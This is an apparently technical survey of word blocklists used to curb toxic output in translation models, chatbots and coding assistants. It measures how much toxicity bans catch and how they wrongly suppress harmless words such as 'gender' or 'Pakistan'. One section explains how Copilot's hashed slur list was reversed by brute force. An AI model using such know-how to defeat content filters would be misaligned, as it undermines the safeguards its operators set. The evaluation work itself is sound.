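In 17 of the 18 cases, MinTox had banned "porqueria" itself. The ban covered the tokens "por", "quer" and "ia", and the model wrote the word again as "por", "qu" and "eria". In the remaining case, MinTox had banned a stronger word and the model produced "porqueria" instead. MinTox did not remove "porqueria" from any sentence in this test. The problem also occurred in languages other than Catalan. Averaged over the target languages, a banned word returned under another segmentation in 9.4% of cases on HolisticBias and 6.4% on FLEURS, a speech benchmark based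 on FLORES.

Repeating the search wouldn't solve this by itself, because MinTox would tokenize "porqueria" the same way and ban the same three tokens again. It would have to ban the tokens the model used, or all possible segmentations, as the team proposes.

In Spanish, the number of detected insults fell from 826 to 59. In the new translations, the reviewers found another 17 insults that ETOX had missed. Sixteen were "burro" (donkey), used as an insult, and one was the English word "imbecile".

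### What the second search writes instead

Costa-jussà and colleagues describe six kinds of replacement. The examples below are in Catalan, except for the nonsense one, which is in French.

| Kind | English source | First translation | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | "plump father" | "estúpid" (stupid) | "robust" (sturdy) |
| Related translation | "scruffy dads" | "estúpids" (stupid) | "esgarrifosos" (dreadful) |
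| Change of register | "stinky grandparent" | "estúpids" (stupid) | "malhumorats" (bad-tempered) |
| Deletion | "swole women" (very muscular) | "folles" (mad) | No adjective |
| Nonsense | "redneck husbands" | "débiles" (moronic) | "rocheux" (rocky) |
| Unlisted insult | "hunky grandma" | "idiota" (idiot) | "burra" (donkey) |

They don't report how often each kind occurs. They think the first four may improve the translation or leave it no worse, nonsense may make it worse, and an unlisted insult is the worst result because the detector no longer finds it. Deletion is more harmful than this suggests. In the deletion example, the full source sentence was "I think swole women are the worst", and the new translation said that women are the worst.

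Banning an insult can't supply a translation the model hasn't learned. García Gilabert and colleagues found that the correct translation was usually missing from the beam, so removing the insult often left only other wrong translations. Costa-jussà and colleagues trace many added insults to rare words. For these words, they suggest giving the model resources a human translator would use, such as a dictionary, or letting it fall back on a literal translation.

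### The same list finds, bans and scores

The Toxicity-200 word lists determine which translations need a second search and which words to ban. ETOX then uses the same lists to score the result, so all six kinds of replacement count as successes, including a new insult that isn't on the list. In one Russian translation, the second search produced the same insult with a different grammatical ending that wasn't on the list, and this also counted as a success.

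The manual check gives some idea of how much this inflates the result. By ETOX's count, hits in the Spanish sentences fell from 856 to 63, or by 93%. With false positives removed and the 17 missed insults added, the count fell from 826 to 76, or by 91%. So in sentences where ETOX first found an insult, MinTox worked almost as well as the automatic score indicates. But the reviewers didn't look at any other sentences, so their check provides no evidence about insults that were never on the list.

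The FLORES figure has a different weakness, since most of the ETOX hits that people checked were not real insults. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, people checked FLORES translations by the larger NLLB model in eight languages and found that only five of ETOX's 37 hits were real. García Gilabert and colleagues examined the smaller model, which was used in the MinTox comparison, in six languages and found nine hits, none of them real. One was in a French sentence about *Homo erectus*. Another was in a Portuguese sentence about cats that hunt deer, presumably because the word for deer can also be an insult.

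If other languages are similar, the fall from 0.592% to 0.033% came largely from MinTox removing harmless words. This may also explain why ReSeTOX barely lowered the figure, since it tries to preserve the original translation and so is less likely to replace a correct word. The fall on HolisticBias, from 0.407% to 0.030%, is better evidence that MinTox removes real insults. People who checked hits on that test set found that all 1,827 in Spanish and all but one of 898 in French were real insults, but 29 of 49 in Simplified Chinese were false positives.

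MinTox can also be tested with a detector that doesn't use the list. *Seamless* scored the second version of SeamlessM4T with both ETOX and MuTox, a toxicity classifier trained on labelled speech and text. With text output on HolisticBias, MinTox lowered added toxicity from 0.10% to 0.02% when measured with ETOX (an 80% drop), but from 2.84% to 2.81% when measured with MuTox (a drop of about 1%).

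The two results are compatible. MinTox retranslates only sentences in which ETOX finds an insult, about 0.1% of the total here, so it could hardly have lowered the MuTox figure by more than 0.1 percentage points. The averages also cover different languages, 91 for ETOX and 20 for MuTox. MuTox makes mistakes too, so the 2.81% isn't a count of real insults. Still, the word list doesn't catch most of what MuTox labels as added toxicity.

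ReSeTOX did much better when a second detector scored it, because the test included only translations that ETOX had already flagged. In six languages, added toxicity fell by 65.8% according to ETOX and by 58.9% according to Detoxify, the second detector. Three Spanish speakers who compared 200 pairs of translations also preferred the ReSeTOX versions for accuracy and for having fewer insults.

### Added toxicity since MinTox

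Better models have reduced the problem without a ban. On HolisticBias, the second version of SeamlessM4T added listed insults to 0.10% of its text translations even without MinTox, compared with 0.23% for the first version. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025), a collection of serious English–German translation errors, reports that large language models rarely produce openly toxic errors, so it includes correct translations with insults inserted to provide enough examples. However, German has plenty of training data, and the HolisticBias study found that the languages with the most added toxicity tended to have little of it.

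*Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, still treats added toxicity as a serious error and reports that users mind it more than a missing insult. It introduces OmniTOX, a trained classifier for all 1,600 languages, whereas ETOX and MuTox cover about 200. Such a classifier could trigger a second translation. But a score for a whole sentence doesn't identify the tokens to ban, so a system like MinTox would still need a word list or some other way to locate the offending word.

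Other recent work addresses insults that translation removes. *Toxicity-Aware Few-Shot Prompting for Low-Resource Singlish Translation* (2025) aims to preserve harmful expressions when translating Singlish, the informal English of Singapore. Some moderation systems translate posts into English before running a toxicity classifier, and *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can hide toxic content as well as add it. A translator that always banned listed words would make this worse. MinTox avoids this only when its source-language word list includes the insult in the post.

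## Measuring what the blocklist misses

The reviewers who checked MinTox's Spanish output had to read the translations to find insults that were not on the word list. A log of blocked words doesn't include the words the blocklist missed, so to measure misses, a team has to judge text that the blocklist let through.

### Recall, precision and false-positive rate

Suppose a team collects 1,000,000 completions from a completion tool with the blocklist switched off. Reviewers judge 5,000 of them offensive. The blocklist would have stopped 2,000 of the completions, including 500 of the offensive ones.

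| | Judged offensive | Judged acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Let through | 4,500 | 993,500 | 998,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of offensive completions that the blocklist stops, here 500 / 5,000 = 10%. Precision is the share of stopped completions that are offensive, 500 / 2,000 = 25%. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable completions that the blocklist stops, 1,500 / 995,000, or about 0.15%.

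Three quarters of the completions this blocklist stops are harmless, even though its false-positive rate is only 0.15%, because acceptable completions outnumber offensive ones by 199 to 1. Overall accuracy is an even less useful measure, since the blocklist makes the right decision on 99.4% of completions, while allowing every completion would be right for 99.5%.

Misses are harder to count when the ban runs inside beam search, because the search replaces blocked text with other text that may also be offensive. Suppose a blocklist stops 500 of 5,000 offensive completions. If 50 of the 500 replacements were also offensive, users would see at least 4,550 offensive completions instead of 4,500. A team therefore needs to measure both recall on output without the ban and the share of offensive text in output with the ban on. Published tests usually include only the share of offensive text with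 the ban on.

### Safe beam blocking

The most direct test of a blocklist in beam search comes from Facebook. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (2020), Xu, Ju and colleagues tried several ways to make a 2.7-billion-parameter chatbot less offensive. Facebook had trained the chatbot on 1.5 billion examples from Reddit, then on smaller sets of conversations written by crowdworkers. The chatbot composed replies using beam search with a width of 10. In one variant, called safe beam blocking, the search could not produce any word or phrase on a list. The researchers tested ParlAI's word list and the Carnegie Mellon list separately.

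Each version replied to 2,000 Reddit conversations. Without a ban, 1.7% of replies contained a word on ParlAI's list, and either ban reduced this to zero. But a toxicity classifier still flagged 9.1% of replies with ParlAI's list and 7.9% with the Carnegie Mellon list, compared with 10.0% without a ban. On another 2,000 conversations, written by crowdworkers instructed to avoid toxic language, the classifier flagged 1.8% of replies without a ban and 1.8% or 1.7% with one, depending on the list.

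In the Reddit test, 34 of the 2,000 replies (1.7%) contained a listed word, and the classifier flagged 200 (10.0%). At least 166 of the flagged replies therefore contained no listed word, so the recall of ParlAI's list, measured against the classifier, was at most 17%. Blocking the listed words reduced the number of flagged replies by only about 18, which suggests that the classifier had accepted some of the 34 original replies or also flagged some of their replacements.

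The ban also barely lowered F1, which here measures how many words a reply shares with the one a person gave. It fell from 0.182 to 0.181. Xu and colleagues concluded that the chatbot still produced unsafe replies made entirely of permitted words, and they dropped the method.

Their examples show how ordinary such replies can be. When a crowdworker wrote that women belong in the home, the chatbot without safety measures answered "They sure do." When another called old people gross, it agreed and said it liked playing with its dogs in the park. A blocklist could not usefully include "they sure do", because the phrase is offensive only as an answer to certain remarks.

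### The classifier gate

The same study tested a classifier gate, which checks both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If the classifier labels either one unsafe, the system changes the subject, for example by offering to talk about Cheetos. The test used 180 conversations in which crowdworkers had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something offensive, and three people judged each new reply.

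Without the gate, 55.0% of the replies (99) were acceptable. The gate raised this to 87.2% (157), and training its classifier on thousands of other conversations of the same provocative kind raised it to 94.4% (170). People who compared conversations with and without the gate had no significant preference for either. In ordinary chat, the first version of the gate changed the subject in 2.6% of replies, and the better-trained version did so in 0.3%.

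These results can't be compared directly with those for beam blocking, because Xu and colleagues didn't include beam blocking in the human test. The gate also had the advantage of being able to react to a provocative message whatever the chatbot was about to say, and the final classifier was trained on conversations much like those in the test. Even so, the gate replaced 58 of the 81 unacceptable replies with acceptable ones, and many of those 58 must have contained no listed word, since the same chatbot rarely used listed words even on Reddit.

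### Two tests with scored prompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, tested a blocklist under sampling. They took 100,000 English sentences from the web, cut each in half and had GPT-2 generate 25 continuations of the first half, each up to 20 tokens long. Perspective API, a toxicity classifier developed by Jigsaw and Google, scored each continuation from 0 to 1. The blocklist was Shutterstock's, and the filter stopped GPT-2 from generating any token that would complete a listed word.

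They reported the highest score among each prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored 0.5 or more.

| Prompt | Average maximum, no filter | Average maximum, filter | At least one toxic, no filter | At least one toxic, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.42 | 33% | 27% |
| Non-toxic | 0.51 | 0.48 | 48% | 43% |
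| Toxic | 0.75 | 0.68 | 88% | 81% |

Further training on non-toxic text worked better, lowering the average maximum to 0.37 for non-toxic prompts and 0.57 for toxic ones.

Both measures describe the worst of 25 continuations, which makes the filter look weaker than it would in a tool that shows one suggestion. If every toxic prompt carried the same risk, an 88% chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 would mean that each continuation had about an 8.1% chance of being toxic, because 1 − (1 − 0.081)^25 ≈ 0.88. With the filter, the 81% chance would mean about 6.4% for each continuation, or about a fifth fewer toxic continuations. This is a rough estimate because real prompts vary in risk.

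Some of the remaining toxicity may come from words that were on the list. Gehman and colleagues say they encoded each word as a sequence of tokens, but they don't say whether they also added the versions with a leading space or capitals, which are needed for a complete ban.

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, found a much larger effect with 403 words from the same source. They tested a method called SASA on Meta's 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, with and without a word filter. SASA estimates how toxic a text is becoming from the model's internal representation of it, then shifts the probabilities of the next tokens away from toxicity.

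With SASA at its weakest setting, adding the filter cut average maximum toxicity from 0.829 to 0.517. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation fell from 94.2% to 49.5%. Perplexity rose from 5.72 to 14.15, which suggests less natural text. At SASA's strongest setting, the filter cut average maximum toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178, and perplexity rose from 7.20 to 19.66.

Ko and colleagues did not test the filter alone. Their nearest test combined it with the weakest setting of SASA, which by itself had lowered average maximum toxicity only from 0.87 to 0.829. With the filter added, toxicity fell to 0.517, and the filter was responsible for most of that further drop.

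### Why the results differ

Both studies used Shutterstock's list, which lowered average maximum toxicity by at most 0.07 in one and by 0.31 in the other, so the choice of entries is unlikely to explain the difference.

The prompts explain part of the difference. Ko and colleagues used only the "challenging" prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, which had led all five unprotected models in the original study to produce highly toxic text. Many of these prompts are toxic themselves. Others stop partway through a stock phrase, such as "full of", where a swearword is a likely next word, and banning that one word can change the score completely. The Reddit conversations Facebook used rarely led to a listed word, so the ban had little to remove.

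The classifiers also measure different things. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors rely too heavily on swearwords and slurs. For unprotected Llama 2, Ko and colleagues report Perspective API scores of 0.929 for profanity, 0.76 for insults and only 0.249 for attacks on someone's identity. Removing a swearword can therefore lower the overall score even if the hostility remains. The classifier in the Facebook test came from a project that asked people to write offensive messages an earlier classifier would miss, so it probably responded more to hostility without swearing.

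A maximum score is also a poor measure of how bad the worst text is. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) reports that Detoxify, another toxicity classifier, gives almost the same top score to a wide range of toxic text. For example, a line of dialogue in which a character swears while objecting to a live-streamed murder scored 0.9956.

Models differ in how much of their offensive output contains listed words. In the Facebook test, GPT-2 used listed words in 5.7% of its Reddit replies, and the classifier flagged 8.0%. DialoGPT, a chatbot whose developers had removed offensive forums from its training data, used listed words in 0.1% of its replies, but the classifier flagged 21.4%. The blocklist might have stopped most of GPT-2's flagged replies but could have stopped almost none of DialoGPT's.

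How each team applied the ban may also matter. Ko and colleagues set the probability of banned words to zero but don't say how they handled words that the tokenizer splits. If they banned every piece of those words, the filter would have blocked far more than 403 words, which could help explain the larger drop in toxicity and the jump in perplexity.

All three studies used models that are now old. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found low toxicity scores for most language models it tested, with high scores in some extreme cases. According to *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026), newer models mostly respond to non-toxic prompts with non-toxic text, but they still tend to give toxic replies to toxic prompts.

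If a model produces little toxic text to begin with, any filter has little to remove. In one test in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), the unprotected model's average maximum toxicity was 0.044, and SASA at its weakest setting lowered this to 0.043. These figures are low partly because the test used three continuations per prompt instead of 25, and generated them with little randomness. But in another test in the same paper, the unprotected model scored 0.572, so a team can't assume that its own model has low toxicity before filtering.

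### Insults in ordinary words

Implicit toxicity is hostility expressed through stereotypes, insinuation or coded language. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) reports how common it is in three datasets of sentences, mostly from social media and Wikipedia comments. It accounts for 86.56% of the sentences labelled as hate speech in the first dataset, 34.05% of the offensive sentences in the second and 35.01% of the toxic sentences in the third.

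These shares set a rough upper limit on recall. A blocklist that stopped every explicit sentence and no implicit one would have a recall of about 13% on the first collection, 66% on the second and 65% on the third. The limit is rough because a model's own output may have a different mix of explicit and implicit sentences, and an implicit insult can contain a listed word. Still, a team that mainly wants to prevent hate speech should expect much lower recall than one that wants to prevent swearing.

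Adding entries does little to raise the limit on what a blocklist can catch. *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (2026) describes a method that collects the words associated with toxic output from several models. Most of the top words were predictable, such as "stupid" and "lazy", but the top five for two of the four models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, also included "not". The paper explains this with a text by a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, that contained the phrase "are not capable of being civilized", and the method recorded all six words as signals of toxicity. Banning "not" would ruin ordinary sentences, and banning the whole phrase would stop only that wording.

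Work on training data supports the same conclusion. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) looked for the tokens in training text that make a model more toxic, and trained the model to avoid them. They found that toxicity is rarely confined to one token, and that including the neighbouring token on each side made the method substantially more effective. They write that keyword filters often fail to catch subtle patterns that depend on context.

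In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) removed web pages that contained words from an adapted Carnegie Mellon list, then used a language model to filter out pages whose text made a hateful statement a likely continuation. Models trained on text that passed both filters produced less toxic output than models trained on text that passed only the blocklist.

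Classifiers also have trouble with implicit toxicity, so a classifier's count of misses may be too low. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that standard toxicity classifiers perform worse on implicit than on explicit hate. Language models used as judges have a similar weakness. *When to Invoke* (2026) reports that they often rely on the mere mention of a demographic group, which makes their scores inconsistent.

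### Coded terms and weakly covered languages

Chinese internet users sometimes replace an offensive word with an innocent one that sounds the same, and a model trained on their posts can learn the substitute along with its meaning. *Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes a way to detect these substitutes in finished text. The system looks for words that sound like an entry in a list of toxic words. For each match, a language model estimates how probable the written word and the listed word are in that sentence. If the listed word is more probable, the system treats the written word as a substitute.

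The second step is necessary because most words that sound like an insult are used innocently. It also makes the method hard to use during beam search, because the comparison uses the words after the suspected substitute, which the search has not yet produced. A newer model doesn't remove the need for such a method, since models from the recent Qwen3.5 family did worse on the paper's test than the matching system running on Baichuan2-7B, an older model.

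Blocklists for languages with little coverage, such as Tetum, may lack even plain insults. *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compared several ways to remove toxicity from text in Tatar, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia. The simplest was deleting the words on a published list. The strongest existing methods it compared were large commercial language models.

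A team may also have no way to measure the problem. RTP-LX is a set of toxic prompts and outputs that people adapted and labelled for each language. It covers 28 languages, according to *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models*. Meta's Toxicity-200 word lists cover about 200. For most languages with a word list, a team would therefore have to collect its own examples and find native speakers to judge them.

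### A test procedure

The inputs should come from ordinary use of the product, with a separate set of difficult ones. A combined figure would depend mainly on how many difficult inputs the team included. For each input, the team generates text with the blocklist off and again with it on. Beam search normally gives the same result for the same input, so any difference comes from the blocklist. Reviewers can then read the pairs that differ to see whether the replacement is also offensive.

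A simple random sample contains too few offensive texts to be useful. In the invented example at the start of this section, 2,900 random completions would include about 15 offensive ones, and the blocklist would have stopped one or two of those. A better method is to divide the completions into three groups with a toxicity classifier and then judge a sample from each.

| Group | Completions | Judged | Offensive in sample | Estimated total offensive |
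|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped by the blocklist | 2,000 | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Let through, flagged by the classifier | 10,000 | 500 | 150 | 3,000 |
| Let through, not flagged | 988,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 1,482 |

Estimated recall is 500 / (500 + 3,000 + 1,482), or about 10%. A team that skipped the last group would get 500 / 3,500, or 14%, because it would count only the misses that the classifier recognised. The last group also contributes most of the uncertainty. Three offensive texts in a sample of 2,000 are consistent with about 300 to 4,300 in the whole group, which puts recall between roughly 6% and 13%. Judging more texts from this group would narrow the range.

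The judges should speak the language well and see the text that came before the completion, but they should not know whether the ban was on. Using three judges per text, as in the Facebook study, allows a majority decision. Human judgement is needed even with a good classifier. When Gehman and colleagues checked 100 GPT-2 continuations themselves, they agreed with Perspective API on 80%, compared with 88% for web documents.

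The classifier must be independent of the blocklist, which ETOX was not in the MinTox tests. Xu and colleagues similarly argue that a classifier gate looks flawless when scored by its own classifier, and that its score from a different classifier depends heavily on how similar the two are. They therefore recommend using only human judges to evaluate a gate.

Perspective API is no longer a practical choice for a new test because the service will end on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Its scores could also change between versions, which is one reason *TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as the judge instead. A team that does the same should keep a copy of the exact model and its instructions, since a hosted model can change too. It should also compare the model's verdicts with those of the human judges.

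Finally, the team sorts the misses by cause. If a listed word appeared in an unexpected segmentation or with different capitalization, the expansion needs fixing. If the text contains an offensive word or phrase that isn't on the list, a reviewer can consider adding it. If every word is ordinary, as in "They sure do", the text belongs in the test set for a toxicity classifier, because any new entry that blocked it would also block much harmless text.

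## Measuring what the blocklist wrongly stops

Users are more likely to report a miss than a false positive, because they can screenshot an insult but usually can't tell when a filter has removed a suggestion. GitHub's Copilot is an exception, because its users are programmers and some of them investigated why suggestions were missing.

### The Copilot list

In 2021, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found a list of 1,170 hashes in Copilot. A hash is a number computed from a word. Software can hash each word and check the result against the list, so the list doesn't have to contain readable slurs.

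These hashes were easy to reverse. Dolan-Gavitt's *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format* (2021) shows that the function starts with a fixed number. For each character, it multiplies the running total by 33, combines the result with the character's code and keeps 32 bits. Copilot didn't mix a random value, called a salt, into each entry, so anyone could hash a dictionary once and compare the results with the whole list. Dolan-Gavitt adapted a standard password-cracking program to do this.

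Another program, which Dolan-Gavitt posted under the username moyix, used a graphics card to try every 11-letter string. There are about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ such strings but only 4.3 × 10⁹ possible hashes, so an average of about 850,000 strings share each hash. Almost all are gibberish, and a person has to pick out the real word. In September 2021, a commenter reported a method that took about a minute on an ordinary processor.

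Copilot's false positives came from the entries on its blocklist. Dolan-Gavitt recovered most of the list, which included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" alongside slurs. Dolan-Gavitt told NYU that some entries looked more like an effort to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. The filter can also block an innocent word that shares a hash with a listed one, but with 1,170 entries the chance for any given word is only about one in 3.7 million.

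Copilot checked the programmer's input and the finished completion against the list. It did not mask tokens during generation, and hashes of whole words would have been of little use for that because they don't reveal which tokens spell each word.

The case still matters for token bans, because an entry that is wrong for a filter is also wrong for a ban, and the ban may do more damage. Suppose a programmer is filling a menu with country names and "Israel" is on the blocklist. A filter on finished text withholds the suggestion, and the programmer types the names by hand. A beam search with the token banned can go straight from "Ireland" to "Italy", and the programmer may accept the list without noticing that Israel is missing.

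The input check, which a token ban lacks, can block output throughout a file that already contains a listed word, even if the model was about to write something unrelated.

### Suggestions that stop at "gender"

In a bug report on GitHub's forum, *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a user complained that Copilot stopped working on code containing words such as "gender" or "sex". The user called the behaviour unexpected and undocumented, and guessed that GitHub feared what a model trained on biased data might write. The same fear led to Gmail's pronoun ban. One reply came from someone in the fashion industry, where age and gender are basic categories in the data. The archived thread contains no explanation from GitHub.

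The report was already open by late January 2025, when users of the discussion site Lemmy talked about it in *Copilot purposely stops working on code that contains hardcoded banned words*. Someone who worked in school technology wrote that Copilot would complete "HomePhone" but not "Gender". Another user quoted a comment, then about three weeks old, from a hospital employee whose colleagues were trying to record sex and gender identity consistently across old and new systems. A third, who was writing a program to detect slurs, found that Copilot wouldn't work on the file until the list of slurs was removed.

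Other users couldn't reproduce the problem. One had used Copilot to analyse census data without difficulty, and another had asked for and received a script to sort contacts by gender. Part of the disagreement came from confusing Copilot Chat, which answered questions about gender, with the autocomplete feature, which stopped at the word. The reports are good evidence that some programmers lost suggestions, but not of how many did.

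As of July 2026, GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions described content filters that scan both prompts and responses and block harmful or offensive material. Its description of the filters doesn't mention a word list, so it doesn't show whether "gender" still stops a suggestion. GitHub tests for risks including hate, sexual content and violence, which all concern harmful output that the filters fail to block. It also measures how often suggestions appear, but wrongly blocking suggestions for one field name would barely change that average.

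### Three sources of error

The oldest kind of false positive comes from matching a blocked word inside a longer one. When the internet provider AOL entered the British market in 1996, people in Scunthorpe couldn't register because the town's name contains an obscenity. According to Vice's *Internet filters tried to get us to stop swearing*, customer support told one resident that for AOL's purposes the town was now called "Sconthorpe".

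Darius Kazemi's WordFilter blocks some harmless words by design. It has about 70 entries and rejects any text that contains one, even inside another word. Veale (2024), in *From Guard Rails to Epic Fails*, lists "Scunthorpe" and "homology" among the words it stops. Kazemi was "willing to lose a few words like 'homogenous' and 'Pakistan'" to avoid letting offensive words through.

This is a reasonable trade for the automated Twitter accounts that Kazemi built, because a bot that discards one post can generate another, and nobody is waiting for a particular post. Schlesinger, O'Hara and Taylor (2018) object in *Let's Talk About Race* that a bot with this filter treats Pakistan and its diaspora as if they didn't exist. Their objection is stronger for a product that people rely on to write. A typing assistant with the same filter would fail repeatedly for people with family in Pakistan and almost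 never for anyone else.

Other false positives are whole words that have an innocent sense. In 2016, Coca-Cola let people add their own text to animated images, with a word filter to protect the brand. The writer Ian Bogost ran an English dictionary through the filter and found that it rejected "capitalism", "igloo" and "taco". Veale notes that few of the blocked words were offensive alone, but many could be used in an attack on the company or a racist insult. A team that tries to anticipate every such combination will eventually block a large share of the dictionary.

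People ordinarily use identity terms such as "gay" and "Jewish" to describe themselves, but these words also often occur in abusive text that a team wants to block. Adding them to the blocklist stops some abuse, along with any harmless text that uses the same words.

### Who bears the cost

The largest study of a public word list's side effects is *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, a 2021 audit of C4, the training collection filtered with Shutterstock's list. It rebuilt C4 without that filter and compared the two versions.

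The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The discarded pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones about 430, presumably because a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word. The audit sorted 100,000 discarded pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The other 69% of pages were not necessarily false positives, since a page can be hateful without being sexual.

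Among identity terms, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to be filtered out. The researchers read a sample of 50 discarded pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating. Most of the sampled pages were the kind the list was meant to remove, but the errors disproportionately affected gay and lesbian people.

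The differences between dialects were larger. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. Software assigned each page's dialect from its vocabulary, which does not establish who wrote it. The percentages also include pages that the list correctly removed.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, includes the same list. It tested two word lists, two older toxicity classifiers and three guardrails, which are language models trained to check other models' input and output, on sentences from the web. The table shows how often five of these systems flagged sentences that mentioned cisgender people (those whose gender matches the sex recorded at birth) or transgender people.

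| System | Cisgender | Transgender |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase list of slurs | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-Guard (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% |

These percentages cover only sentences that at least one word list or older classifier had already flagged, so they don't show that Shutterstock's list blocks three quarters of all mentions of transgender people. The pattern also depends heavily on which words a list contains. The Hatebase list showed the opposite pattern because it has no vocabulary associated with transgender people.

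Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the lists and older classifiers flagged. That suggests very low precision, but the sample deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students were also deciding whether to remove text from a collection, and someone might keep a sentence there but not want an email assistant to suggest it.

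Classifiers make similar errors. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that they often treated group names such as "black" as signs of hate speech. The services also wrongly blocked slurs that the targeted group had reclaimed, as well as replies to hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest.

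In *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry*, Shukla, Chong and colleagues (2025) tested AutoMod, which filters viewers' chat messages on the streaming site Twitch. They had a language model use 20 sensitive expressions in harmless sentences, for example to educate or encourage. AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at a middle setting and 98.5% at the strictest. Across four general datasets, the strictest setting blocked 16% of acceptable messages, ranging from 2% to 41% depending on the dataset. A false-positive rate therefore means little without a description of the acceptable text used to measure it.

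### Chatbots that avoid race

Schlesinger and colleagues studied how blocklists affect conversation. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay began posting racist and sexist abuse within a day of its release, and other bot developers were astonished that Microsoft had apparently not used a blocklist. By 2017, blocklists were the standard safeguard.

Schlesinger and colleagues argue that a chatbot can't talk about race if its designers have removed the vocabulary, and that people need to have these conversations for many reasons, such as to discuss history or to explain to a child what it means to be a person of colour in America. Removing the words also doesn't remove racism from what the chatbot has learned. The researchers recommend training chatbots on a wide range of respectful conversations about race.

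Better training doesn't solve the problem if the ban remains. A model may have learned to discuss Pakistan accurately and tactfully, but a hard ban on the word "Pakistan" still forces it to describe the country without naming it or change the subject.

### From training data to decoding

The C4 audit's evidence about blocklist entries applies directly to decoding. If a word appears mostly in harmless pages about medicine, banning it during decoding will mostly affect harmless sentences about medicine.

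C4's filter discarded a whole page for a single word, while a hard ban blocks only the word and lets the text continue. C4's percentages, including the 42% figure for African American English, therefore don't indicate how many suggestions a ban would change.

A filter that withholds a whole answer is closer to the C4 case, and it too wrongly blocks longer texts more often. Suppose each word of an acceptable text has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching an entry by mistake, independently of the others. A five-word suggestion then has a 0.05% chance of being wrongly blocked. For a 1,000-word answer, the chance is 1 − 0.9999^1000, or about 9.5%. A list that works well in an autocomplete tool may therefore block too many acceptable answers to be usable in a chat assistant.

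Filtering the training data can also hide false positives at the decoding stage. After the word list was applied, only 0.07% of the pages in C4 were in African American English. A model trained on C4 would seldom write in that dialect, so banning the dialect's words would rarely change its output, and a test of the ban would show few errors.

### Finding the errors before users do

A team can run Bogost's dictionary test on its own filter with little effort. The input should include countries, towns, surnames and, for a coding tool, common field names. Native speakers can then review every word the filter stops. The test shows which words are affected but not how often people need them.

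Counting each entry's hits in acceptable text, as in the study of film subtitles, gives an estimate of how often the blocklist wrongly stops text. Ngo and colleagues found words from their list in 2.3% of the examples in a standard test set for language models. Some of those examples were hateful, so the share wrongly flagged was below 2.3%.

The results also need breaking down by subject. Suppose 2,000 of a million acceptable completions mention Pakistan, and the blocklist stops all of them and nothing else. The overall false-positive rate is 0.2%, but the rate for completions that mention Pakistan is 100%. Testing sentence pairs that differ in one word, such as "My parents are from Pakistan" and "My parents are from Portugal", exposes this kind of error quickly. In beam search, the team should generate text for each pair with the blocklist on and off, because the model may treat the two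 countries differently even without it.

### Remedies and their limits

Whole-word matching keeps the blocklist from wrongly stopping "Scunthorpe", "homology" and "Pakistan". It also lets through compounds and inflected forms that substring matching would catch, so the team has to list those separately. It doesn't help with "gender", which is blocked as a whole word.

Program code makes it harder to tell where a word ends. The Lemmy discussion began with a complaint that Copilot also stopped when programmers put "trans_" before the names of transaction data. If a filter splits names at the underscore, "trans" counts as a whole word. Another user reported that suggestions disappeared after the first three letters of "assert", a common programming command, and came back after the fourth. The filter had apparently treated the unfinished word as a complete one.

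Exceptions for context can allow innocent uses of blocked words. A coding tool could allow "gender" as a field name but still check sentences in comments. However, each exception can also let offensive uses through. Twitch streamers can permit particular expressions in their chat, but Shukla and colleagues note that this also permits abusive uses of them.

A classifier doesn't necessarily judge better than a blocklist. Stranisci and colleagues measured how closely the three guardrails agreed with Shutterstock's list, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard both scored about 0.50, and Llama-Guard scored 0.25. Ngo and colleagues used a language model to find hateful web pages by context instead of by word, but human reviewers judged 83% of the pages it selected to be harmless.

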